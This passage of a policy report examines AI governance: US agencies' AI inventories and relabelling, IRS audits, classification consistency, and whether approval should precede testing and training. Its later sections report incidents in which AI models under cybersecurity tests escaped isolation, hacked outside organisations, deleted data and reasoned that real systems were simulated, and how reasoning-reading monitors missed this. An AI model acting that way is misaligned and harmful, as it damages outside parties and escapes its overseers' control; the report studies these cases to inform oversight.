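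| Labor | Listed one high-impact use, and said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short |
| NASA | Listed one high-impact use, without a completed independent review |
| State | Retired one high-impact use, and gave no information on appeals for two others |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Relabelled one use as not high-impact, and had not met all the requirements for another |
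| Energy | Relabelled two deployed uses as not high-impact |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Posted no updated inventory and did not answer the reporters |

The Department of Veterans Affairs, which withdrew four uses of AI, offers the best evidence that the deadline had some effect. Its high-impact uses include AI that helps review colonoscopies and breast exams. The withdrawn uses no longer had to meet the requirements, and if the department had also stopped relying on them, patients no longer faced their risks. The department could bring them back once it had done the required work.

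The other 90 are harder to judge. The department filled in all nine compliance fields for each of them, 810 entries in total, but an entry can record that staff tested a system without showing whether the test was hard enough to find a problem. In the invented example, 70% of assessments found the main problem. An agency could complete every field and still have a much lower success rate.

A NASA spokesperson said the agency's one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that staff were still developing the monitoring protocols and that nobody had completed the independent review. That review is part of the impact assessment, so the assessment was also incomplete. Readers could check the spokesperson's claim because NASA had published an entry for each practice, not just the word "compliant".

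The General Services Administration, which manages much of the federal government's purchasing and property, said it had not had to stop any AI use for failing to comply. Its inventory did not give risk levels, so outsiders could not tell how many of its uses had to comply.

The Department of Homeland Security has left a much larger gap by not updating its inventory. Its agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and check their identity against a biometric database. The department may have assessed the app thoroughly, but nobody outside government, including the people photographed, can tell from the public record. A partial government shutdown had restricted the department's work for more than 50 days. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, did not accept this as an excuse, because agencies had known the deadline for a year. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center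 for Democracy & Technology added that agencies had been working on similar requirements since March 2024, when the previous administration issued them.

Waivers were rare. The only one FedScoop describes is for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work. The Department of Energy's Chief AI Officer waived the tool's independent review, but the inventory lists it as not high-impact, and such tools do not need waivers. The department may have applied the practices for high-impact tools as a precaution, or either the waiver or the classification may have been out of date. In either case, a simple count of waivers would be misleading.

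Anex-Ries expects waivers to become more common and thinks they could indicate how well agencies are managing risk. But relabelling a use takes less paperwork than getting a waiver and removes every required practice at once, which makes waivers a weaker indicator. A low number of waivers is therefore reassuring only if agencies have relabelled few uses.

### Telling a correction from an escape

The EPA changed the label on an AI-powered records management system. The Department of Energy did the same at Oak Ridge National Laboratory for Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI assistants, and Copilot for Microsoft 365, the company's assistant for office software.

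Each change may have been a correction. An employee who asks an office assistant to shorten an email does not decide anything about anybody's rights, and a cautious official might have labeled the product high-impact without thinking about how staff use it. But the inventory would look the same if an agency had dropped the label because it had not done the required work, and had kept using a dangerous system.

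Records of actual use would be the best evidence of whether the new label is right. If the laboratory's logs show that staff use the assistant only for meeting notes and software help, the label is probably right. If a manager uses it to rank job applicants, that use may well be high-impact, whatever the inventory calls the product. M-25-21 classifies uses, so one label for a general office assistant can hide a few serious uses among thousands of trivial ones.

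The written reasons would help too, especially if they include facts that others can check. "Staff cannot use this system to decide requests from the public, and we have removed its access to those files" describes a change that an auditor could verify. "The system supports staff" could describe almost any AI tool in government, including the welfare agency's benefits tool.

Timing is weaker evidence. A label that changes the day before a deadline looks suspicious, but people also reread old labels before a deadline and notice honest mistakes. Comparing how many labels move up with how many move down, on the theory that honest mistakes should go both ways, would be unfair to an agency that started out too cautious. The Office of Personnel Management thought many agencies had been too cautious with hiring tools.

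A better check is to have several people independently reclassify the use without knowing its current label or how much work the change would save the agency. They would need a description of the use, a sample of outputs and some of the decisions that followed. If they choose "not high-impact", the change is probably a correction. If they choose the old label, the agency should explain what they missed.

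The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, has a partial version of this check. Under its policy, a senior official reviews findings that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact, and can override them. The number of overrides would be informative but not conclusive. If the official had approved all of the last 50 findings, the staff might be classifying uses correctly, or the official might be signing without reading. The IRS could find out by adding a few findings it knows to be wrong, as evaluators did when they planted valid claims among the welfare agency's flagged files.

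An agency that reports no high-impact uses also warrants scrutiny. The National Science Foundation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration each reported none in April. In September, the Small Business Administration's inspector general concluded that the agency needed better classifications for high-impact uses (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). That finding makes the agency's report much less convincing, though it does not establish that any particular use was mislabeled. The other two agencies' reports could still be correct.

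### The IRS audit

The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration independently audits the IRS. In September 2026 it published *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices*, a report on how the IRS manages the risks of AI. The report was issued on 24 September, according to Targeted News Service.

*Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the auditors found documents describing numerous testing procedures for one of five cases and no testing documentation for the other four. Programme managers and data scientists told the auditors that staff had checked the quality of the data for the agency's AI uses. They acknowledged that better documentation would probably improve decisions about risk, but they had not made it a priority.

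Staff may well have done the checks, but without a written record, an approving official cannot tell from the file whether they did. The official also cannot find out what the staff tested, which results worried them, or whether a later version of the system did worse. If the only data scientist who remembers the tests leaves the agency, the next team has to start again.

Five cases are too few to give a rate for the whole agency. Even if the auditors had chosen them at random, the true share without testing documents could be from about 30% to almost 100%. The finding is still worrying, much more so than it would be for a grammar checker, because the auditors were looking at high-impact AI, which M-25-21 requires agencies to test before deployment.

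The IRS accepted the recommendation to standardise its data checks and told the auditors it had already standardised them. It also agreed to complete impact assessments by November 2026 for high-impact uses that were already deployed. At least some of those assessments were therefore unfinished more than five months after the April deadline. This is stronger evidence of a missed stage than the missing test documents, because an impact assessment is itself a document, and staff cannot have completed one without writing it down.

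Some uses may never have reached the first stage. The IRS inventory did not include all the ways the agency was using AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO, 2026), a March report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. FedScoop reported that the Treasury Department's inventory listed 61 IRS uses, up from 49 a year earlier. In late September, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) put the number of uses in the hundreds and noted that the agency had not yet assessed the risks of some of them. The difference between the two counts does not measure how many uses the inventory missed, because the counts may use different definitions and the agency may have added many uses in between.

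In the invented example, all 1,000 proposals went through screening. If ten of the 100 high-risk uses had never been registered, screening would have caught 72, and about 45 would have been protected instead of 50. An agency can look for unregistered uses without asking staff to report them, for example by comparing its inventory with its software purchases and network logs.

GAO also found that staff cuts had left the IRS without enough skilled employees to support or develop new AI tools, and that the agency had no workforce plan for finding and filling the gaps. The shortage could also weaken assessment, since the people who can build a model are often the ones who can explain its failures. It may explain some of the missing paperwork too, though managers said they had given the paperwork low priority.

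The Department of Agriculture has had a similar problem. Its auditors found that it had put introducing AI ahead of security controls, and that its critical AI systems did not fully meet governance and security requirements, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. In the invented example, a failure like this would lower the 90% success rate for controls. An agency can therefore lose some protection at every stage, and an audit of one stage makes the whole process look better than it is.

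### How consistently people classify AI systems

Better enforcement alone will not fix the problem if two careful people read the same description of an AI system and disagree about the system's risk class. In 2023, while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify by risk 106 AI systems that companies use in areas such as marketing, production and human resources.

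| Result under the draft Act | Share of systems |
|---|---|
| High-risk | 18% |
| Low-risk | 42% |
| Unclear | 40% |

The true share of high-risk systems could therefore have been from 18% to 58%. For a company planning its budget, the number of systems that needed the full set of requirements could have varied more than threefold. Two companies selling the same product could also have put it in different risk classes in good faith.

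These percentages are out of date because legislators have since changed the classification rules and the Commission has drafted guidelines on them. Some of the unclear cases may now be easy to classify, while phrases such as "significant risk" have created new unclear cases. The study still shows that a rule can be hard to apply even for people who have studied it closely and have no reason to misapply it.

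An "unclear" result is also different from a disagreement. To measure consistency, an organisation would have to ask several people to assess the same descriptions separately, then compare their answers. The Australian pilot did not do this, because each agency assessed its own uses. The Digital Transformation Agency reasonably judged that counting planned controls made inconsistent ratings more likely, but it did not measure how often two officers disagreed.

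Measuring how often officers agree takes some care because dangerous uses are rare. Suppose two officers classify the same 100 proposals and each marks ten as high-risk, but only five proposals are marked by both. They agree on 90 of the 100 proposals, but on only five of the 15 that at least one of them marked high-risk.

| | Second officer: high-risk | Second officer: not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
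| First officer: high-risk | 5 | 5 |
| First officer: not high-risk | 5 | 85 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 proposals, which sounds excellent. But two officers who each picked ten proposals at random would agree on about 82, because most proposals would get a low rating from both. A common statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

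Chance-corrected agreement here is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. A manager may find a simple count more useful. At least one officer rated 15 of the proposals high-risk, but both officers did so for only five. For the other ten, whether the proposal got a full assessment would depend on which officer received the form.

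One inexpensive remedy is to have two officers screen each proposal and send it to assessment if either marks it as high-risk. If each officer caught 80% of dangerous uses and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch 96%. In the first example, that would raise the number of protected uses from about 50 to about 60. In practice, officers share training and read the same description, so their mistakes would overlap and the gain would be smaller. The procedure would also send more harmless proposals to assessors who may already be overloaded.

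Officers can also agree on the wrong rating. If the benefits team describes its flag as advisory, ten officers might all mistakenly rate the tool as low-risk. So a consistency test should include some old cases whose outcomes are known. For example, an agency could mix in the original descriptions of systems that later caused harm, with the names removed, and see how many officers would stop them today.

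### Comparing assessments with what happened later

Audits mostly check whether an agency has an inventory, a classification, an assessment or a control. Checking whether a completed assessment correctly predicted the harm that followed is much harder, and there is little public evidence on it. OpenAI's report on its long-running model comes close to providing it, because it describes failures that the company's earlier evaluations had missed, but it covers one model and comes from the developer.

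A comparison should separate three kinds of error: failing to mention a harm, underestimating how often it occurs, and relying on a control that does not work. The welfare agency named the right harm, wrongful stops, but relied on a weak control. An auditor who only checked whether the file mentioned wrongful stops would have found no error.

The later records can be wrong too. Suppose a quarter of the 800 claimants who wrongly lose a payment each year appeal and win. The agency's records would then show 200 wrongful stops, the same number predicted in its assessment. The prediction would look correct only because the other 600 people did not appeal, and the auditor might recommend the agency's method to others. To avoid this, the auditor would have to recheck a random sample of stopped claims, including those without an appeal.

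When performance records are poor, an auditor may have no trustworthy data against which to check even an excellent assessment. *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports an inspector general's finding that the data the IRS collects on its taxpayer chatbots are too unreliable to show whether they work well. Organisations therefore have to decide before launch what they will record, because they usually cannot reconstruct the data afterwards.

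An accurate prediction can also look like a false alarm, because a harm that the team predicts and prevents does not appear in the records. A team that fails to predict a harm may look better than it should, because nobody monitors for unexpected harms. Comparing fully assessed systems with all the others does not help much, since agencies choose the most dangerous systems for full assessment. Those systems could cause more harm than the rest even if every assessment had made them safer.

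An agency with too few assessors could use a lottery to test whether full assessments make a difference. Suppose it has 40 borderline proposals that its rules do not require it to assess fully, and time to assess 20. It could choose the 20 at random and record complaints, errors and design changes in both groups for a year. Because the selection was random, a large difference between the groups would probably be due to the assessments. The agency should keep clearly dangerous proposals out of the lottery, and 40 projects would be too few to show much about rare disasters.

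Incident reviews are a more modest option that any organisation could start now. After each serious harm, somebody who did not work on the project could read the system's file and record which stage failed. In the invented example, about 50 high-risk uses stayed unprotected. Screening had missed 40% of these, assessment had failed to find the main problem in 48%, and controls had failed in the remaining 11% or so. If an agency's real incidents mostly involved systems that screening had rated low, it would have good reason to change its screening questions before spending more on assessments. It should also count the systems that have no file because they were never registered.

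## Whether approval at deployment comes too late

Incident reviews normally start with systems already in use, and most approval rules are likewise based on the assumption that a system cannot hurt anybody until it is put into use. The official therefore signs at the end of the process. M-25-21 requires tests before deployment, the EU AI Act will require a conformity assessment before release, and Australian agencies must finish their assessment before launch.

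Waiting until deployment to approve a system assumes that developing and testing it harms no one. This is nearly true for the benefits tool. When the agency runs the tool on past claims, it can wrongly flag 2,000 of them without stopping any payments, because nobody acts on the flags. The main exception is privacy, which is why the GDPR may require an assessment before development starts. A drug trial, by contrast, needs its own approval, often years before anyone can sell the drug, because the trial itself exposes people to it. In 2026, tests of AI models also harmed people who had nothing to do with the tests.

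### Tests that reached real systems

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. In September, it added a fourth case and examined the causes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

All four cases happened in hacking exercises that Anthropic regularly runs before it releases a model. In these exercises, which an outside partner had built, a model has to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The instructions also did not specify which systems were part of the exercise. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into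 its released products.

| Model | What went wrong in its reasoning or task | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It kept describing the internet as a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was real | It published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It recognised that a company was real, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the fictional target's name | It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
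| An internal research model | It concluded that it was using a copy of the whole internet | It broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it recognised its mistake |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It could not abort its task | It broke into outside systems |

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models often described their surroundings as simulated in their reasoning. It changed its view after researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and added clues that its surroundings were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their task recklessly. It found no sign that they had tried to hide their actions or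 had any goal beyond the exercise.

These attacks were rare. In its first search, Anthropic checked about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which a model might have reached the internet and found an attack on a real organisation in six of them, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company that ran 500 tests would have about a 2% chance of at least one attack. A frontier developer runs so many tests that it can expect several attacks before it has released anything.

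The first search also missed some transcripts. The fourth incident took place in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, while collecting records for the evaluation group METR, so the officials who decided on the release of Opus 4.6 could not have considered it. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. METR is conducting its own investigation and can interview Anthropic's employees.

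The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models also began in a test. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards in an internal cybersecurity evaluation when they got past the controls meant to isolate them. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, but they compromised some of its systems and part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. A research model that OpenAI did not plan to release did most of this, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

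The same report describes a milder failure during training. On 20 September, a model practising search tasks used a configuration fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, a person began to investigate three minutes later, and staff stopped the job after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and added two independent barriers. This failure did little damage, but it came less than three months after the Hugging Face attack, so it was sensible to stop until staff understood why containment had failed.

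### Why a decision at release would not have prevented this

In the hacking exercises, the assessment itself caused the harm. Anthropic's tests were among the checks a careful official would want before approving a model, and stricter release rules would probably have led to more such tests. For the research models, there might never have been a release decision.

Outsiders were also less protected during these tests than they would have been after release. Anthropic checked its current product safeguards against the three incidents it had studied in depth. The anti-hacking filters on its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three, and the filters that stop dangerous actions in its coding product would have blocked two. OpenAI reached a similar conclusion about its public safeguards and the Hugging Face attack.

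Developers still need to remove safeguards for some tests, because refusals would hide what the model can do. Somebody should therefore approve the test conditions separately, before testing starts, and leave the decision whether to release the model to customers until the results are available.

That earlier approval could have been simple in Anthropic's case. The company believes that none of the four incidents would have occurred if the test environments had been isolated as intended. An engineer could have checked the isolation by trying to reach an outside website from inside the environment. Outside partners must now meet Anthropic's requirements before they run unreleased models without safeguards against hacking, which amounts to an approval before testing.

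Isolation is not always possible, because some tests need an internet connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test. The model took unauthorised actions on the live internet. Before a test like this, an official should see exactly which systems the model may access, what technically prevents it from accessing others, and who is monitoring it.

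Clear instructions help too, but only with some models. When Anthropic's researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 became much less likely to continue. Mythos 5 responded less to clues that its surroundings were real, so relying on a warning in the instructions would have been unwise.

### OpenAI's three phases

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate phases. Before a model moves to the next phase, both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review.

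| Phase | What the model can reach | What OpenAI mainly relies on | What OpenAI does before this phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | An environment without internet access | Containment and monitoring | Tests the containment continually, but the two reviews come later |
| Internal deployment | The internet, staff messages, source code and company infrastructure | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring | Tests the model's alignment and how easily people can monitor it, and installs the same misuse filters as for the public |
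| External deployment | Customers and their systems | Alignment, filters and investigation of suspicious use | Runs wider safety tests, reviews alerts from internal use and, for the most capable models, brings in outside testers |

The review before internal deployment improves on a single decision at release. Staff who use a new model for their daily work give it access to systems it could use to do a lot of damage, and OpenAI's trial of its long-running model had already shown that internal use can reveal failures that tests miss. The tests before internal deployment look for specific failures, such as evading security restrictions, and replay past coding work to see how the model tends to behave.

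But a review before each move means two reviews, and neither comes before the research phase. The Hugging Face attack and the September failure both happened in that phase, where OpenAI relies on continuous controls. It keeps training offline, has its strongest models try to break out, and monitors everything the frontier models produce. If a model reaches the internet, the system is supposed to stop the job automatically.

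日本時事新聞 lists OpenAI's reasons for being stricter here than its release rules might suggest. Models in research have not finished safety training. Researchers sometimes run them on a much larger scale than any customer could, as when OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. During training, models also take huge numbers of actions that no one reviews individually.

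OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This figure isn't directly comparable with the two and a half hours in September, because the 35 seconds start when a person or an automatic system gives the order, while most of the September delay came after the monitor had raised the alarm. If detection again took 15 minutes and the automatic stop worked, the model would be online for about 16 minutes. If the stop depended on a person who needed two hours to decide, the faster switch would make almost no difference.

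OpenAI still decides whether its own models pass. Earlier reviews give its staff and board more chances to stop a model but do not make either more independent.

### Safety cases for training

In September, OpenAI addressed the lack of approval before training. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that "structured safety documentation should be required" before anyone continues a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case.

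The idea needs some adapting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as arguments about deployment in a given context, but a model in training has no users, and it will change before anybody deploys it. The argument therefore has to be mostly about the place where it runs. Suppose a developer wants to continue a run for two more weeks. Its safety case might make four claims:

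| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The model cannot reach outside systems | Other strong models tried to escape from the same environment and failed |
| If it does, staff or monitors will notice within 15 minutes | Testers staged escapes without warning the monitoring team |
| Its output will stop within one minute of detection | Staff timed unannounced shutdown drills |
| It could do little lasting harm in those 16 minutes | Specialists studied what it could reach and do in that time |

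The first claim gets weaker as training makes the model more capable. The models that tested the containment may be less capable than the one the run produces, so a failed escape in week one is weaker evidence that the containment will hold in week two. This is a good reason to require approval to continue a run, not just to start it. The approval should expire after a set time or a set gain in capability, and the developer should then repeat the tests.

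The second claim can fail if a monitor relies on the model's account of its actions. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the surroundings as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions, caught these behaviours reliably. An official should therefore ask whether the staged escapes included a model with a plausible excuse.

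The last claim is the hardest to support. Sixteen minutes is too short for most of the work in Anthropic's incidents, where each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours. But a faster model could do more in that time, and a single stolen password could cause harm long after the connection closed.

Developers still have little good evidence for arguing that a model is well behaved and would not attack anyone. Anthropic's audits before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, partly because it had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in about 30%. The improvement is hard to interpret because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that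 the test was simulated. OpenAI agrees that developers cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research.

While OpenAI's largest planned training run was on hold in August, the company did smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Small runs are a sensible source of evidence before a large one, but a larger model may behave in ways the smaller runs never showed.

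In September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for safety cases. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November it had introduced safety cases into its process, and it said it would stop training if the evidence fell short of its standard. Outsiders still need to know what that standard is and whether anyone independent will check the safety cases.

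OpenAI has since proposed that all frontier developers show that their safeguards are adequate before they exceed agreed limits on capability. This could reduce the competitive disadvantage of waiting, because rivals would have to wait too. The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model, but according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal doesn't specify the capability limit or what a developer must do to pass the check.

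### Whether EU law covers tests before release

The 2026 incidents have also exposed a disagreement about the AI Act. Many of its duties begin when a company places a model or system on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point, except for testing in real-world conditions.

On the narrow reading, the Act does not cover these cases, because the models were still being tested, the companies had not yet released them, and some were research models that nobody planned to sell. The tests were also supposed to run in isolated environments, so a lawyer could argue that an accidental internet connection did not turn them into the kind of real-world testing that the Act regulates. Other laws, such as those against hacking, would still apply. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute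 whether the Act covers these cases.

The wide reading starts from Article 55, which requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks that may come from a model's development. The word "development" would have little effect if a company could ignore everything that happens before release. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to people familiar with the Commission's inquiries, the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

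OpenAI's compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, defines systemic risk to include severe harm from developing or storing a model. But OpenAI applies the framework to models it has deployed externally, and only "in some cases" to models it uses internally, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. A research model confined to a test environment fits neither category well, even if it breaks out.

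The narrow reading seems stronger for a model that its developer never intends to release, because Article 2(8) explicitly mentions testing. The wide reading is more persuasive for a model that later goes on sale. Even if the law exempts the test, it does not exempt the risk assessment for the release, and that assessment should take account of a test in which the model attacked a real company. Giving a system to staff in a European office may also trigger duties that testing it does not, because the Act counts supplying a system for the company's own use in the EU as putting it into service.

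The Commission has not yet said publicly which reading it accepts. Its AI Office, which gained enforcement powers on 2 August, sent both companies requests for information, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October. The office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report. The Commission also wanted to know whether the attacks had affected any EU-based organisations.

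In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. If it finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

However, a fine would not amount to an approval stage. Even on the wide reading, a developer would have to assess the risks of its research but would not need anyone's permission to start a training run. If EU legislators want to require approval before training starts, they will probably have to add that requirement to the law.

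### When approval at deployment is early enough

Most organisations that approve AI do not train frontier models. A welfare agency that buys a finished benefits tool cannot supervise the vendor's research, and a second formal approval would take time from its other work. The governance team in the earlier example spent all 400 of its working days screening 200 proposals and fully assessing 15. If each of those 15 also needed a five-day approval before testing, the team would lose 75 days, enough for almost four full assessments.

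This argument is convincing for tools that only give information to staff. A flag from the benefits tool has no effect unless a person or another system acts on it. As long as the agency tests the tool on copies of old files, approval at deployment comes early enough, and an additional approval would protect nobody.

The argument fails if the test is connected to a real system. Suppose the agency tests the tool on a copy of its payment system, but a technician forgets to disconnect the copy from the bank. Three hundred payments stop over a weekend, although no official has approved the tool. This is the same kind of mistake as in Anthropic's tests, and it can happen with a model that isn't especially capable. A rule that a second person confirms the disconnection before the test starts would be enough to prevent it, without a five-day approval.

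Approval at deployment fails more seriously for agents. If the agency buys an agent that can read email, fill in forms and change records, it will usually test the agent by giving it an account and seeing how it does. Once the agent has that account, it can send a claimant's medical details to the wrong address. The danger to the agency therefore begins on the first day of the trial, even though the vendor may have finished the product. An official should approve the agent's access before the trial starts, even if the decision about general use comes months later.

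### Which systems need an earlier approval

Approval at deployment comes too late if the system could affect anyone outside the project before then. A system's importance is a poor guide to whether it could. The benefits tool could ruin people once it is in use, but it is harmless in a sealed test. An experimental agent with no planned customers could break into a hospital's computers during testing.

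| System | When somebody should first approve it | What that person should check |
|---|---|---|
| A tool that only advises staff, tested on copied data | Deployment | The completed assessments and control tests |
| An agent that can send messages, spend money or change records | Before it first gets access to real accounts | Its permissions, a spending or action limit, and a working stop switch |
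| A capable model tested with its safeguards off | Before the test | Isolation, the list of permitted targets, and live monitoring |
| A frontier model in training | Before the run starts, and again at intervals | Containment, detection and shutdown, tested against strong models |
| A frontier model for the developer's own staff | Before internal deployment | Alignment tests, access limits and monitoring of real work |

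In every row but the first, the system needs another approval before wider deployment, because containing it does not show how it will treat customers. The earlier approval can be much narrower. An official who approves a two-week test needs to know only what the model can reach and how quickly staff can stop it, not whether it gives good medical advice.

Frontier developers should not leave this decision to the team running the experiment, which wants its results and may be the least likely to suspect its own setup. In Anthropic's exercises, the developer and the outside partner both assumed the test environment was isolated, and the models' instructions reflected the same assumption. Before a test begins, somebody outside the team should have to see evidence that an attempt to connect to outside systems failed.
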